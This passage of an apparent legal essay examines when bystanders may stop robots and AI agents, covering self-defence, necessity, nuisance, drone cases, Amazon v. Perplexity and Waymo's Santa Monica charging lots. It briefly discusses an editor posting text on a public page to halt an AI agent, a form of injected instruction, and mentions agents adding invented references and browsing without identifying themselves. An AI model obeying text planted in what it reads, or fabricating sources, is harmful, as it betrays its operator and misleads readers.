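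That is a good argument against stopping machines for being annoying, but people follow custom partly because they care what others think of them. An absent or anonymous operator, like MJ Rathbun's, escapes most of that pressure. The burden of tolerance also falls unevenly. A delivery robot that most pedestrians can sidestep may block a wheelchair user's way day after day.

### What would make a stop power legitimate?

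These arguments support a stop power only under certain conditions. The first is that public rules state in advance who may stop which machines, and on what grounds. Perez argues that a stop button is only the technical part of an institution that must also settle who has authority, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Published rules would let operators plan for interruptions and give bystanders some confidence that they were acting lawfully.

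A bystander's response should also be proportionate. Smith notes that someone who removes a nuisance from a neighbour's land must give notice, use no more force than is reasonably necessary and have an urgent reason. For agents, this would usually mean first asking the machine or its operator to stop if there is time, then pausing the machine, and never damaging it when a pause would be enough.

Bystanders are harder to hold accountable. Epstein accepts quick private remedies partly because a court can review them afterwards. A landlord who wrongly evicts a tenant can be identified and can pay damages, but a passer-by who presses a stop button and walks on may be hard to identify and have little money. Lichtman suggested that copyright owners might have to post a bond before flooding file-sharing servers with false requests. Requiring a deposit from pedestrians would be absurd and would exclude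 many of the people most at risk. It seems more workable to penalize bad-faith stops and keep a record of what the robot was doing.

Someone who is not a party to the dispute should then review the stop quickly. American copyright law offers a model for a stop that expires. As Lichtman describes it, an internet provider that takes down suspect material in good faith is immune from liability, but it must notify the person who posted it and restore it after about ten business days unless the copyright owner has obtained a court order. A similar rule for robots would have to use a period of minutes rather than days.

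Safeguards that deter pranksters can also deter frightened people, so the conditions should probably become stricter as the stop gets longer. A halt of a minute or two could require little more than an honest and reasonable fear, while keeping the machine stopped for an afternoon should require a decision by someone independent. Theorists would still disagree about when to limit self-help. Epstein would generally keep a self-help remedy until there was clear evidence of widespread abuse. Katyal, who fears that individual self-help leads to vigilantism, would involve public authorities from the start.

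### The blocked wheelchair user and the unwelcome agent

The woman in the wheelchair has a strong claim. The robot edging towards her threatens her safety and freedom of movement, she can see the danger better than a distant operator can, and a short halt barely inconveniences other people. She is not punishing anyone, and the company gets its robot back undamaged. All four arguments in favour apply, and tolerance does not require her to wait for a collision. Because she may be unable to hold the machine back, a privilege alone is not enough, and she can reasonably demand a control she can use. If the robot has already stopped in her path, though, she needs a way to make it move.

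Now suppose the robot keeps its distance and gives way to everyone, but a resident dislikes seeing machines do a courier's job. The robot poses no serious risk to him, he knows of no danger the operator has missed, and stopping it would not prevent the kind of harm that justifies rescue. He may still fairly complain that nobody consulted residents before the robots arrived. The remedy is a say in the rules, through the council or a public consultation, which he would not get by stopping one customer's delivery.

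The agent that adds invented references to an encyclopaedia falls between these cases. No single edit is an emergency, but together the edits can overwhelm the volunteers and mislead readers. The site's administrators can already exclude the agent from their site, but their claim to halt it everywhere is weaker, because they cannot see what it does on other sites, whose operators may want it there.

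## When does the law let a private person stop someone else's machine?

In the United States, the woman in the wheelchair may not need a legal excuse for briefly stopping the delivery robot. Meddling with another person's movable property is a wrong called trespass to chattels. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the owner can win damages only if the meddler harmed the thing, took it away, or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time. Holding the robot still for two minutes probably does none of these. But this rule only limits what the company can sue for and does not entitle passers-by to handle the robot. The company may use reasonable means to protect it even from harmless interference.

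A longer halt, or one that breaks something, does need an excuse. The common law, which judges have built up case by case, offers four that could apply to machines: defence of persons, defence of property, necessity, and an old remedy that lets someone hold a trespassing thing as security. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, points out in *Robot Law* that the "right" to self-defence is a privilege, meaning a defence against the owner's claim for damage.

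### Defending people

A person may use proportionate force against a threat if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) applies this test to robots that move among the public. The person's belief can be wrong as long as it is reasonable. Harm is imminent only if it is happening or about to happen, so a person may not kick a robot that has already rolled past. A person may also defend someone else under the same conditions.

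Force against a machine is much easier to justify than force against a person. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), who wrote the main legal study of the subject, *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, explained why in a summary of an early draft (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*). The law treats a robot as property and values life far above property. It could well be reasonable to smash a machine to avoid a bruised shin, though nobody may kill a man for that reason. Even destroying the robot will often be proportionate, so most cases would depend on whether the person's fear was reasonable.

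Zhu and colleagues go further and warn engineers that any perception of threat could justify destroying a robot. That seems too strong, because the perception still has to be reasonable and the force proportionate. Someone who ignored a clearly marked stop button and used a hammer instead would have trouble arguing that the force was proportionate. A working button could therefore protect the company's robots as well as the people around them, because it gives frightened people a milder option.

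### When a mistaken attack is lawful

Because the test is reasonable belief, people who know little about robots have more freedom to attack them. Froomkin and Colangelo's *Self-Defense Against Robots* identifies seven problems in existing law. According to its conference abstract, all of them involve uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. A passer-by cannot tell by looking whether a machine carries a camera or will brake in time. Courts make allowances for hasty decisions based on poor information, so they will tend to excuse a person who overreacts to an unfamiliar robot.

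Zhu and colleagues describe three encounters in which a robot follows sensible design rules and still frightens someone. In the first, a robot keeps a polite distance behind a person walking home alone at night, then speeds up to overtake. In the second, a robot tries to stay visible by keeping to the middle of a person's field of view while the person is trying to read the numbers on passing buses. In the third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down. The person doesn't know what the movement means and feels unsafe. A state that engineers consider safe can therefore look threatening to someone nearby.

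The scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper concludes that force would be justified in each. That conclusion is fairly convincing for the walk home but less so for the bus stop, because a robot that stares at someone is not obviously about to hurt them.

The engineers also argue that courts should accept weaker grounds for fear when the threat is a robot, because people and robots share few conventions. They cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. The court held that stepping back restored his right to defend himself, because people understand it as leaving the fight. No robot has an equally familiar gesture. Copying human manners may not help either. In one experiment the paper cites, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but a human more when the human approached slowly. The argument should lose force as robots become ordinary,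 because people who see them every day will find it harder to claim they don't know what robots do.

### Markings, identity numbers and a ban on arms

Froomkin and Colangelo therefore propose banning armed robots in the United States, which would remove one of the worst things a bystander might reasonably fear. They would also require every mobile robot to carry lights and markings that show roughly what it can do, such as whether it has a camera or can record sound or wifi traffic. Each robot would have an identification number, like the one on a car's chassis, listed in a state or national register. Drones would carry radio tags as well, because they are small and their markings are hard to read in the dark.

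The markings would also change what a bystander may do. If an operator had declared in a standard form that a robot was harmless, the law would presume that force against it was unreasonable. Bystanders would learn more about the robot but lose some of their freedom to act on fear, which is fair only if the declarations are true. The *Volokh Conspiracy* post acknowledges that even a fairly small number of liars could ruin the scheme, and proposes punishing a false declaration about as severely as a falsified number plate.

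Parts of this proposal are now law. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires most drones that must be registered to broadcast an identity number and their location by radio. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots requires each one to display a number and identify its operator. Neither rule requires disclosure of what the machine can do, which was the larger part of the proposal.

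As a simpler first step, Zhu and colleagues want robotics companies to state publicly that a person's safety comes first in any physical conflict with a robot, even if the robot is destroyed. They also ask researchers to look for robot behaviour that people interpret consistently, and to record how attitudes differ between groups, especially those that new technology has harmed before. Their last recommendation is for the bodies that write technical standards. The transparency standard of the IEEE, a large engineering association, treats the general public only as people whose data needs protecting, and does not cover how a robot should communicate with someone it encounters on the pavement.

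### Defending property

A robot that threatens only property gets more protection. The property's owner may use reasonable force, which Froomkin and Colangelo judge largely by comparing costs. The owner generally may not do more damage to the machine than the threatened property is worth, with some margin for error. Whether force is reasonable also depends on how urgent the threat is, whether a milder measure would work, and whether anyone else might get hurt. A robot that merely crosses a lawn does almost no damage, so the landowner cannot justify breaking it.

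The defender has to judge the robot's value quickly to make this comparison, so, as Froomkin told GE, the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it. A manufacturer could therefore gain legal protection by making its robot look expensive. The test also applies only when the defender has property to protect. A shopkeeper can use it against a robot that is knocking over a display. The woman in the wheelchair may protect her chair and her shopping, but she has no property right in the pavement.

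Privacy is the most disputed ground for self-help. Froomkin and Colangelo want a broad privilege, because a spying drone will be gone long before a court can act and the victim cannot know what will happen to the pictures. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robot law at the University of Washington, expects judges to be less sympathetic. He says in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that tort law generally disfavours self-help, and that anyone who destroys a drone would probably need to show a physical threat to a person or perhaps to property. Zhu and colleagues report that American common law has not accepted invasion of privacy as a ground for self-defence. A bystander who disables a robot because it is filming would therefore be relying more on a proposal than on settled law.

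### Necessity, and who pays

The privilege of necessity permits a person to enter, use or damage someone else's property when that reasonably appears necessary to prevent a serious harm. A person needs it when a machine is in the way but threatens nobody. Suppose a delivery robot has stalled across a narrow passage and a man on the far side is choking. A rescuer who shoves the robot into a wall and cracks a sensor needs this privilege because she was not defending anyone against the robot.

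Two old boating cases show how the law treats necessity. In the first, *Ploof v. Putnam* (Supreme Court of Vermont, 1908), a man sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children was caught in a storm and tied his boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove the boat ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity could justify using the dock, so the family could sue the owner for casting them off.

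In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a steamship had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by holding it where it damaged the dock. If the storm had thrown a drifting ship against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing.

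Together the cases mean that a person may act and the other party must not prevent it, but the person may still have to pay for the damage. The duty not to interfere comes from *Ploof*. By analogy, a company that remotely restarted a robot while a rescuer was holding it out of the way might be liable for what happened next, as the dock owner was. No court seems to have applied this rule to a robot, but it is the closest the common law comes to protecting a bystander's halt from being overridden.

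Because of *Vincent*, who pays for the cracked sensor depends on which privilege applies. If the robot was about to run someone over, the company pays. If the robot was only an obstacle, the rescuer may owe the price of a new sensor, even though she did the right thing. Someone who acts to avert a public disaster, such as by pulling down a house to stop a fire spreading through a city, generally owes nothing. Two judges dissented in *Vincent*, arguing that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. One could similarly argue that a company that sends robots along crowded pavements accepts the risk that someone will occasionally have to push one aside.

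### Holding a machine as security

The fourth privilege, known by the law-French name distress damage feasant, developed from cases of straying cattle. An occupier of land who finds someone else's animal or object doing damage there may keep it until the owner offers fair compensation. The occupier must seize it before it leaves, and cannot take anything in a person's care and immediate control. The occupier also cannot use this remedy if the thing got in because they neglected a fence they had a duty to maintain.

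Froomkin and Colangelo ask whether a landowner could hold a trespassing driverless car in this way. A robot mower that has damaged a neighbour's flower bed would fit the old rule rather well. A delivery robot is harder, because an employee in another city may be watching through its cameras, and it is unclear whether that counts as immediate control. If it does, seizing a machine would be easier to justify the more independently it acts.

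Legislatures have also narrowed the remedy. In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced it for livestock, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 made it an offence to immobilise a motor vehicle without lawful authority in order to stop its owner removing it. A householder who shut the gate on a stray driverless taxi would have to argue that a medieval rule about livestock gave them that authority. Only occupiers of land can use the remedy, so it doesn't help pedestrians. Occupiers can also bring a claim in nuisance, which has its own rules on self-help.

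### Drones as a test

American courts have had few chances to apply these privileges to agents, but they have heard cases about people who shot at drones. Most of those drones had a human pilot, so the cases are more useful for understanding the law on force against machines than the law on autonomy.

In California, Brett McBay's son shot down a hexacopter belonging to a neighbour, Eric Joe. The two sides disagreed about whose land it had been over. A small-claims court awarded Joe $850, finding that McBay had "acted unreasonably in having his son shoot the drone down" wherever the drone was (Froomkin 2015, *Drone Shooting in the News*). Froomkin thought the location mattered, because a shooter should be liable if the drone was not over the shooter's land. Small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, but this one fits the rule that a harmless overflight does not justify destroying an expensive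 machine.

A Kentucky case ended differently. In 2015 William Merideth shot down a drone that he said was hovering over his property while his daughters were in the garden. The pilot, John Boggs, said it had been much higher and was just passing. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges against Merideth, remarking that he had a right to shoot. Boggs then asked a federal court to declare that the drone had been in federally controlled airspace and to award him $1,500. In *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017) the court dismissed the case because it belonged in state court, so it never decided whether the drone was trespassing or the shot was reasonable.

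Under the usual rule, as set out in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an aircraft trespasses only if it enters the airspace immediately above the land and substantially interferes with the owner's use of the land. Even then, it is doubtful whether damaging a valuable machine is a reasonable response. In Government Technology's *Robotics Law Expert Weighs in on Drone Regulations and Drunk Droning*, Calo says that if a homeowner took a bat to a drone at the window, the homeowner could sue the operator for trespass to land, and the operator could sue the homeowner for trespass to chattels. If the drone flew at the homeowner's face, self-defence would excuse the blow.

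Stopping a machine can also be a federal crime. Section 32 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to wilfully damage, destroy or disable certain civil aircraft, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the FAA regards drones as aircraft. The word "disable" would seem to cover even someone who brings a drone down gently with a net. Jamming a drone's radio link is a separate federal offence, and so would be jamming a pavement robot's. Volokh notes in *The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help* that federal courts recognise self-defence and defence of property even when a criminal statute does not mention them, so a person who swats away a drone that is about to hit a child should have a defence, though someone who is merely irritated probably does not.

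Congress recently gave more officials the power to disable drones, but did not extend it to private landowners. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, allows trained state and local police to disable drones that pose a credible threat. Previously only a few federal departments could do so.

### Stopping software on someone else's computer

A person who wants to halt a software agent usually has to reach someone else's computer, and that may be a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what one is authorised to do, and obtaining information from it. It also prohibits knowingly sending a program, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes making a program or system unavailable, which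 is what a halt does. The Act applies to practically every computer connected to the internet, and victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can sue.

If a Wikipedia editor had guessed the password to TomWikiAssist's server and switched the agent off, they would probably have broken both provisions. Hugging Face would have faced the same problem if it had traced its attackers to OpenAI's research cluster and accessed the cluster to stop them.

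It is an open question whether a victim could plead defence of property. Volokh thinks it would be a mistake to assume that the defence is unavailable, but he accepts that courts might rule it out entirely for computer break-ins. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have protected victims from prosecution if they notified the FBI and then entered an attacker's computer to disrupt the attack. It did not pass. Without a similar law, a bystander who strikes back at an agent may have no legal defence.

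The string of characters that an editor posted to stop TomWikiAssist is a harder case. The editor did not enter anyone's computer. The agent read the string on a public page, as it would have read any other comment. But the editor meant the string to stop a program from working, which is uncomfortably close to sending a command that impairs a system's availability. The better view is probably that people may write what they like on a page they are allowed to edit, and that an operator who sends an agent to read strangers' text accepts some risk from what it finds. That defence would be much weaker if the text made the agent delete its operator's files.

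### Keeping an agent off one's own site

Site owners are in a stronger position on their own computers. They can refuse an agent's requests or close its account, since they normally have no obligation to serve it. It is disputed whether they can also turn to the courts when an agent returns in disguise. Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company, is currently the main test.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in agent can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to identify the agent in the line of text that browsers normally send to websites to identify themselves. Doing so would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

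Amazon won the first round of its case against Perplexity on 9 March, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued an injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a service liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the service's users had given permission. On that reasoning, a user's consent does not protect a service once the site's owner has refused it access.

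The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Perplexity had probably never "accessed" Amazon's computers. The agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's own machine communicates with Amazon. In the court's view, the agent is a tool and not a person, so the user enters the store with the agent's help.

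The panel also worried that a ruling against Perplexity might make its customers guilty of helping it access Amazon illegally. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes in the defendant's favour. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a commentary on Eric Goldman's law blog, repeats a description of the earlier ruling as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to agents and says the appeals court seems to have agreed.

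Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the original case. It now relies on contract instead of hacking law, and it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That accusation could matter a good deal, because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it and said it was not deciding what would follow if Perplexity controlled the agent more directly.

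The same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse shopping saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords.

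The August ruling leaves the right to exclude largely intact. Judge Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. For now, though, Amazon cannot use a hacking statute against the company behind the agent. Contract is narrower because it binds only people who have agreed to the terms. Every Amazon customer with an account has done so, but a small website that anyone can read without logging in may have no such agreement with its visitors. The CFAA would not help the site's owner much either, since the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages probably is not unauthorised access.

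Trespass to chattels may fill part of the gap. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company to stop using automated programs that queried eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California refused to stop a former employee from sending critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, because the messages had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. A court could treat an agent that overloads a server like the programs in *eBay*. It would probably treat an agent that adds a few invented references to an encyclopaedia each hour like Hamidi's emails, because the edits put no strain on the machines, however much work they make for the volunteers.

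## Can neighbours use nuisance law to halt agents?

Nuisance law deals with disturbances that go on for weeks or months. An operator wrongs nobody if its driverless car beeps once while reversing, but residents may have a case if a fleet beeps under their bedroom windows every night. Self-defence and necessity excuse force in an emergency, so they are little help against an ongoing disturbance.

### Private and public nuisance

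A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use and enjoyment of land. Noise, smoke, smells and glare are the usual examples. Whether the interference is unreasonable depends partly on the neighbourhood, the time of day and how long it lasts. In *Halsey v Esso Petroleum*, an English court held that filling oil tankers was reasonable at ten in the morning but not at ten at night. Only someone with a legal interest in the affected land, such as a tenant, can sue, so a passer-by cannot.

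The Restatement defines a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, such as the right to use a highway. California's Civil Code also covers a disturbance that affects a whole neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. Public officials usually bring these cases. The same noise can be both a public and a private nuisance.

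Under the Restatement, an operator that knows its business is disturbing the neighbours and carries on is interfering intentionally. The neighbours do not have to prove why a machine behaves as it does. The operator's knowledge is easy to show after a few complaints. It is usually harder to show that the disturbance is bad enough to count as a nuisance.

### Removing a nuisance without going to court

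Abatement means ending a nuisance, and for centuries the common law has let the victim do it in person. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English judge whose *Commentaries* shaped American law, wrote that a householder could enter a neighbour's land and peaceably pull down a wall that blocked light the house had long received, and that a traveller could cut down a new gate across a public highway. He explained that such injuries affect things people use every day and "cannot wait for the slow progress of the ordinary forms of justice".

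The remedy has four main limits. The victim must normally ask the other party to end the nuisance first, unless there is an emergency or the victim can deal with it without leaving their own land, for example by cutting back an overhanging branch. They must use the least damaging method and must not cause a breach of the peace. They must also act promptly. Blackstone justified bypassing the courts on the ground that nuisances need an immediate remedy, which does not apply to someone who has put up with one long enough to sue.

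In *Lagan Navigation v. Lambeg Bleaching* (1927), a bleaching company cut into a canal company's banks because of flooding on its own land. The House of Lords ruled against the bleaching company. Lord Atkinson said the law does not favour private abatement, and that a person with several ways of ending a nuisance must choose the least harmful one. A method that would injure an innocent third party or the public is not justified at all.

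In *Burton v. Winters* (1993), a neighbour's garage stood about four and a half inches over Mrs Burton's boundary. A court refused to order its removal and left her to claim damages. She kept obstructing and damaging the garage in defiance of court orders, and received a two-year prison sentence for contempt. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence, holding that people may use self-help only in clear and simple cases or in an emergency, and not to obtain what a court has already refused them.

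Courts have good reasons for this caution. People who abate a nuisance themselves are judging their own case, which worried Locke, and they may start a fight. If they are wrong, a demolished wall is hard to restore. Judges can also now issue urgent orders, which weakens the complaint that courts are too slow.

California's Civil Code still includes the old remedy. A person who suffers from a private nuisance may remove the thing that causes it, or destroy it if necessary, as long as they don't breach the peace or do unnecessary injury. A similar rule covers public nuisances, but only for someone to whom the nuisance is "specially injurious".

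### Why a public nuisance requires special harm

The requirement of special harm goes back at least to the 1530s, when the English judge Anthony Fitzherbert gave the example of a trench dug across a highway. The trench inconveniences everyone who has to go round it, and the Crown can prosecute on their behalf. A rider who falls into it at night has suffered a further harm and can sue. Under the Restatement, a person who sues must still have suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public, not just more of the same harm.

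If everyone could sue over a blocked road or clear it themselves, one obstruction could lead to hundreds of lawsuits, or to hundreds of people trying to break it up. Officials can weigh the whole community's interest, including that of people who benefit from the activity. But under this rule, nobody may be able to act when a nuisance harms everyone in the same way and officials do nothing.

Under the English case *Dimes v. Petley* (1850), a person may interfere with an obstruction in a highway only as far as is necessary to get past. If a delivery robot has stopped across the pavement and a wheelchair user has no room to go round, she has a fair argument that she may push it aside, but not that she may tip it over or keep it there. The robot must first count as a nuisance, and a brief and reasonable obstruction, such as a van unloading outside a shop, does not.

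### Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica

The best test so far of nuisance law against autonomous machines comes from Santa Monica, a city beside Los Angeles. In November 2024 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began charging its cars at two lots on Broadway, next to blocks of flats. Voltera operates the chargers, and a third company owns the land.

From early 2025, the city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people. *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, from the local daily newspaper SMDP, describes neighbours waking to 12, 24, 40 or even 85 consecutive beeps as cars reversed. Each site sometimes held as many as 58 cars. Residents also reported flashing headlights, which they said made the street a "mini-Las Vegas", as well as humming, clicking and workers' conversations.

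City officials did not learn that Waymo was using the lots until residents complained in February 2025, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*. But Waymo maintains in its lawsuit that the city's permits had authorised round-the-clock charging for a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

At first the city thought it could do little. State agencies regulate robotaxis in California, and federal safety rules require electric and hybrid cars to make a warning sound when they reverse. SMDP's *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities* reports that the city's code enforcement staff measured the noise and found that it did not break the local noise ordinance. Waymo planted bamboo and cypress around the lots, moved vehicle cleaning to the daytime and told its staff to keep their voices down.

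### Residents who blocked the cars

Some residents stopped the cars themselves by standing in the way or putting orange traffic cones in the alleys. They called this "stacking the Waymos" because each stopped car held up those behind it. A man known as Stacker One told The Samohi, a student newspaper, that he began in earnest in late January 2025 because the city had taken no action. Anyone willing to stand in an alley could stop a car because Waymo had designed the cars to avoid hitting people. Stacker One explained that they have no driver and "they're programmed pretty well to not run you ...", so he could stand in front of one or walk very slowly.

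Waymo had called the police on residents six times by late May, according to Palisades News, and by December its lawsuit cited 53 police reports. The police made no arrests. *Fight between Waymo and Santa Monica goes to court*, by Hernandez in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a court denied the company a temporary restraining order against a resident who had allegedly blocked its cars repeatedly. According to The Samohi, Waymo sued Stacker One in March 2025.

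That refusal did not make the blocking lawful. A court can deny an urgent order because the applicant has not shown enough urgency or evidence, and no court seems to have decided whether the residents were abating a nuisance. They had some grounds to argue that they were, because a person who loses sleep in her own bedroom suffers a different kind of harm from someone who hears a few beeps while walking past, and standing in front of a car does not damage it.

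The argument has several weaknesses, though. Stacker One said he wanted to do anything that might make Waymo stop operating, which is putting pressure on the company rather than removing a noise. He also said he chose the far end of the alley, away from the flats, which was considerate but meant he stopped cars where they disturbed nobody. After the first few months, residents had time to go to court. The blocking also did not always stay peaceful. Nancy Taylor, who lives beside the lots, told The Samohi about a neighbour who put out cones to keep the cars in. A worker moved them, the neighbour put them back, and the two ended up hitting each other, though she said it was not a fist fight.

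### The order to close overnight and the two lawsuits

On 18 November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to demand that overnight operations stop, and threatened to sue. The next day the city sent a letter ordering Waymo, Voltera and the landowner to close the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. The letter alone could not force them to comply, and Waymo kept the lots open while it negotiated. On 10 December the city offered ten alternative demands, including turning off external lights during charging, admitting one vehicle at a time and keeping cars from circulating within half a mile of the lots overnight. The talks failed. Waymo sued on 17 December, and the city filed its own case a week later.

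Waymo argued that it was doing what its permits allowed. The city had never cited it for a violation, and California law limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging unless there is a specific harm to health or safety. The company said a software update had cut the reversing noise by more than 90%. It also pointed to a message the city sent in September, before the council's vote, saying that "complaints from residents regarding noise have subsided" (The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*). It said shutting the lots at night would harm riders across its Los Angeles service area. In November, more than 50,000 of its rides began or ended in Santa Monica.

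The city answered that nobody is entitled to run a business as a public nuisance, and that complaints had continued after the changes to the beeping. Romy Ganschow, the lawyer leading its case, told The Samohi that Waymo had rejected the plan to spread its cars over a wider area as too burdensome. Neighbours supported the city with sworn statements. In one, quoted in FOX LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, Victoria Benchuk said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week.

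The city probably had the better argument on the permits. Permission to use land for a purpose does not normally include permission to disturb the neighbours without limit, and California's Civil Code protects only what a statute expressly authorises. The city's case is weaker on the noise measurements, because it measured the noise itself and found it acceptable. A business can comply with a noise ordinance and still be a nuisance, since a series of sudden beeps at three in the morning may keep people awake even if no single beep is too loud. But the city has to explain why noise within its own limits should count as a nuisance.

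Waymo also blamed the residents. Its lawsuit attributed about 15% of reported congestion incidents to one person who obstructed the entrances. By April 2026, its lawyers were arguing that the city's main witnesses had worked together to disrupt the lots and so produced much of the noise they complained about. The lawyers cited a group chat called the "stacking committee", which had included many of the witnesses. The city disputed the accusation, and The Samohi reports that reliable evidence of blocking existed against only one witness.

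Still, Waymo's point has some support. One of the city's own witnesses, Dylan Moore, said the cars beep when they have to back up because of an obstruction, so blocking a line of them at night could cause the noise the residents wanted to stop. But if Waymo's original figure is right, about 85% of the congestion incidents had some other cause.

### The injunction and its suspension

On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips granted a preliminary injunction that prohibited Waymo from operating the two lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He found a reasonable probability that the city would win. According to FOX LA, he accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but found that their efforts had not ended the nuisance. He also found that the residents would suffer more without the order than Waymo would under it, since the company could still offer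 rides at night in cars it had charged by day (City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026)).

Waymo said it would comply, but warned that the order might reduce its service during some of the most dangerous hours on the road. Its own research puts these between midnight and 4 a.m., according to SMDP's *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*. Keeping rides available during those hours is in the public interest, but the weight of that interest depends on how many night rides the closure would have prevented.

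Waymo appealed. In California, an order that merely preserves the existing state of affairs normally takes effect at once, but an appeal automatically suspends one that requires the defendant to take positive action (California Courts' *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors*). Waymo asked Judge Phillips to suspend his order, arguing that it had already caused "sweeping, irrevocable harm". He refused on 7 August, writing that the request relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay, and contained no new facts to change his view (*Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026)).

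A week later, on 14 August, the California Court of Appeal temporarily suspended the injunction, before the city had filed its reply. The city warned residents that Waymo intended to resume that evening and that they would probably hear the cars again (SMDP's *Waymo wins temporary appeal* (2026)). In September, after reading both sides' papers, the court extended the suspension until the appeal is over. The order quoted in Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) only suspends the injunction, although Hall writes that the court "overturned" it. The appeal court has not decided whether the lots are a nuisance, and the city's claim still has to go to trial.

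### Blocking compared with a public order

Blocking cars was far quicker than getting an injunction. One person could stop a car within seconds, and residents were doing so within about three months of the lots' opening. The injunction came 20 months after the opening and eight months after the council's vote, and it kept the lots closed for 18 nights. But blocking stopped only individual cars, and the lots kept running when residents went home to bed, so it could not give the neighbours the nightly quiet they wanted.

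The public order was also better targeted. It applied to the two sites and the seven hours that had drawn complaints, and left Waymo free to charge cars in the daytime and carry passengers at night. Blocking stopped noisy and quiet cars alike, and may have added to the noise. Even so, the dispute remained unsettled after more than a year and a half of official attention. City staff had found that the noise complied with the ordinance, the council declared it a nuisance, a judge thought the council was probably right, and an appeal court then suspended the judge's order.

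The burdens of blocking an alley and going to court are harder to compare. Standing in an alley is free, but it exposed residents to a lawsuit, the police and a scuffle, and it delayed Waymo and took up its staff's time. The court case took up a great deal of lawyers' time on both sides, and it also burdened some people who had never blocked anything. In April 2026, the 12 residents who had given statements received subpoenas for their messages, photographs and complaints. Taylor told The Samohi that she had spent about 16 hours on hers and felt treated like a criminal. Most of the witnesses could not afford a lawyer. A neighbour who hears of this may decide that an official complaint is not worth the trouble.

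The order had a stronger claim to legitimacy than the blocking of the cars. Elected councillors voted for it, both sides presented evidence, the judge gave reasons and a higher court could intervene. The people who blocked the cars answered to nobody and decided their own case. But not everyone could take part in the process. In June a judge refused to let the landlord join the case as a defendant (*Judge Denies Santa Monica Landlord a Spot in Waymo Litigation* (2026)).

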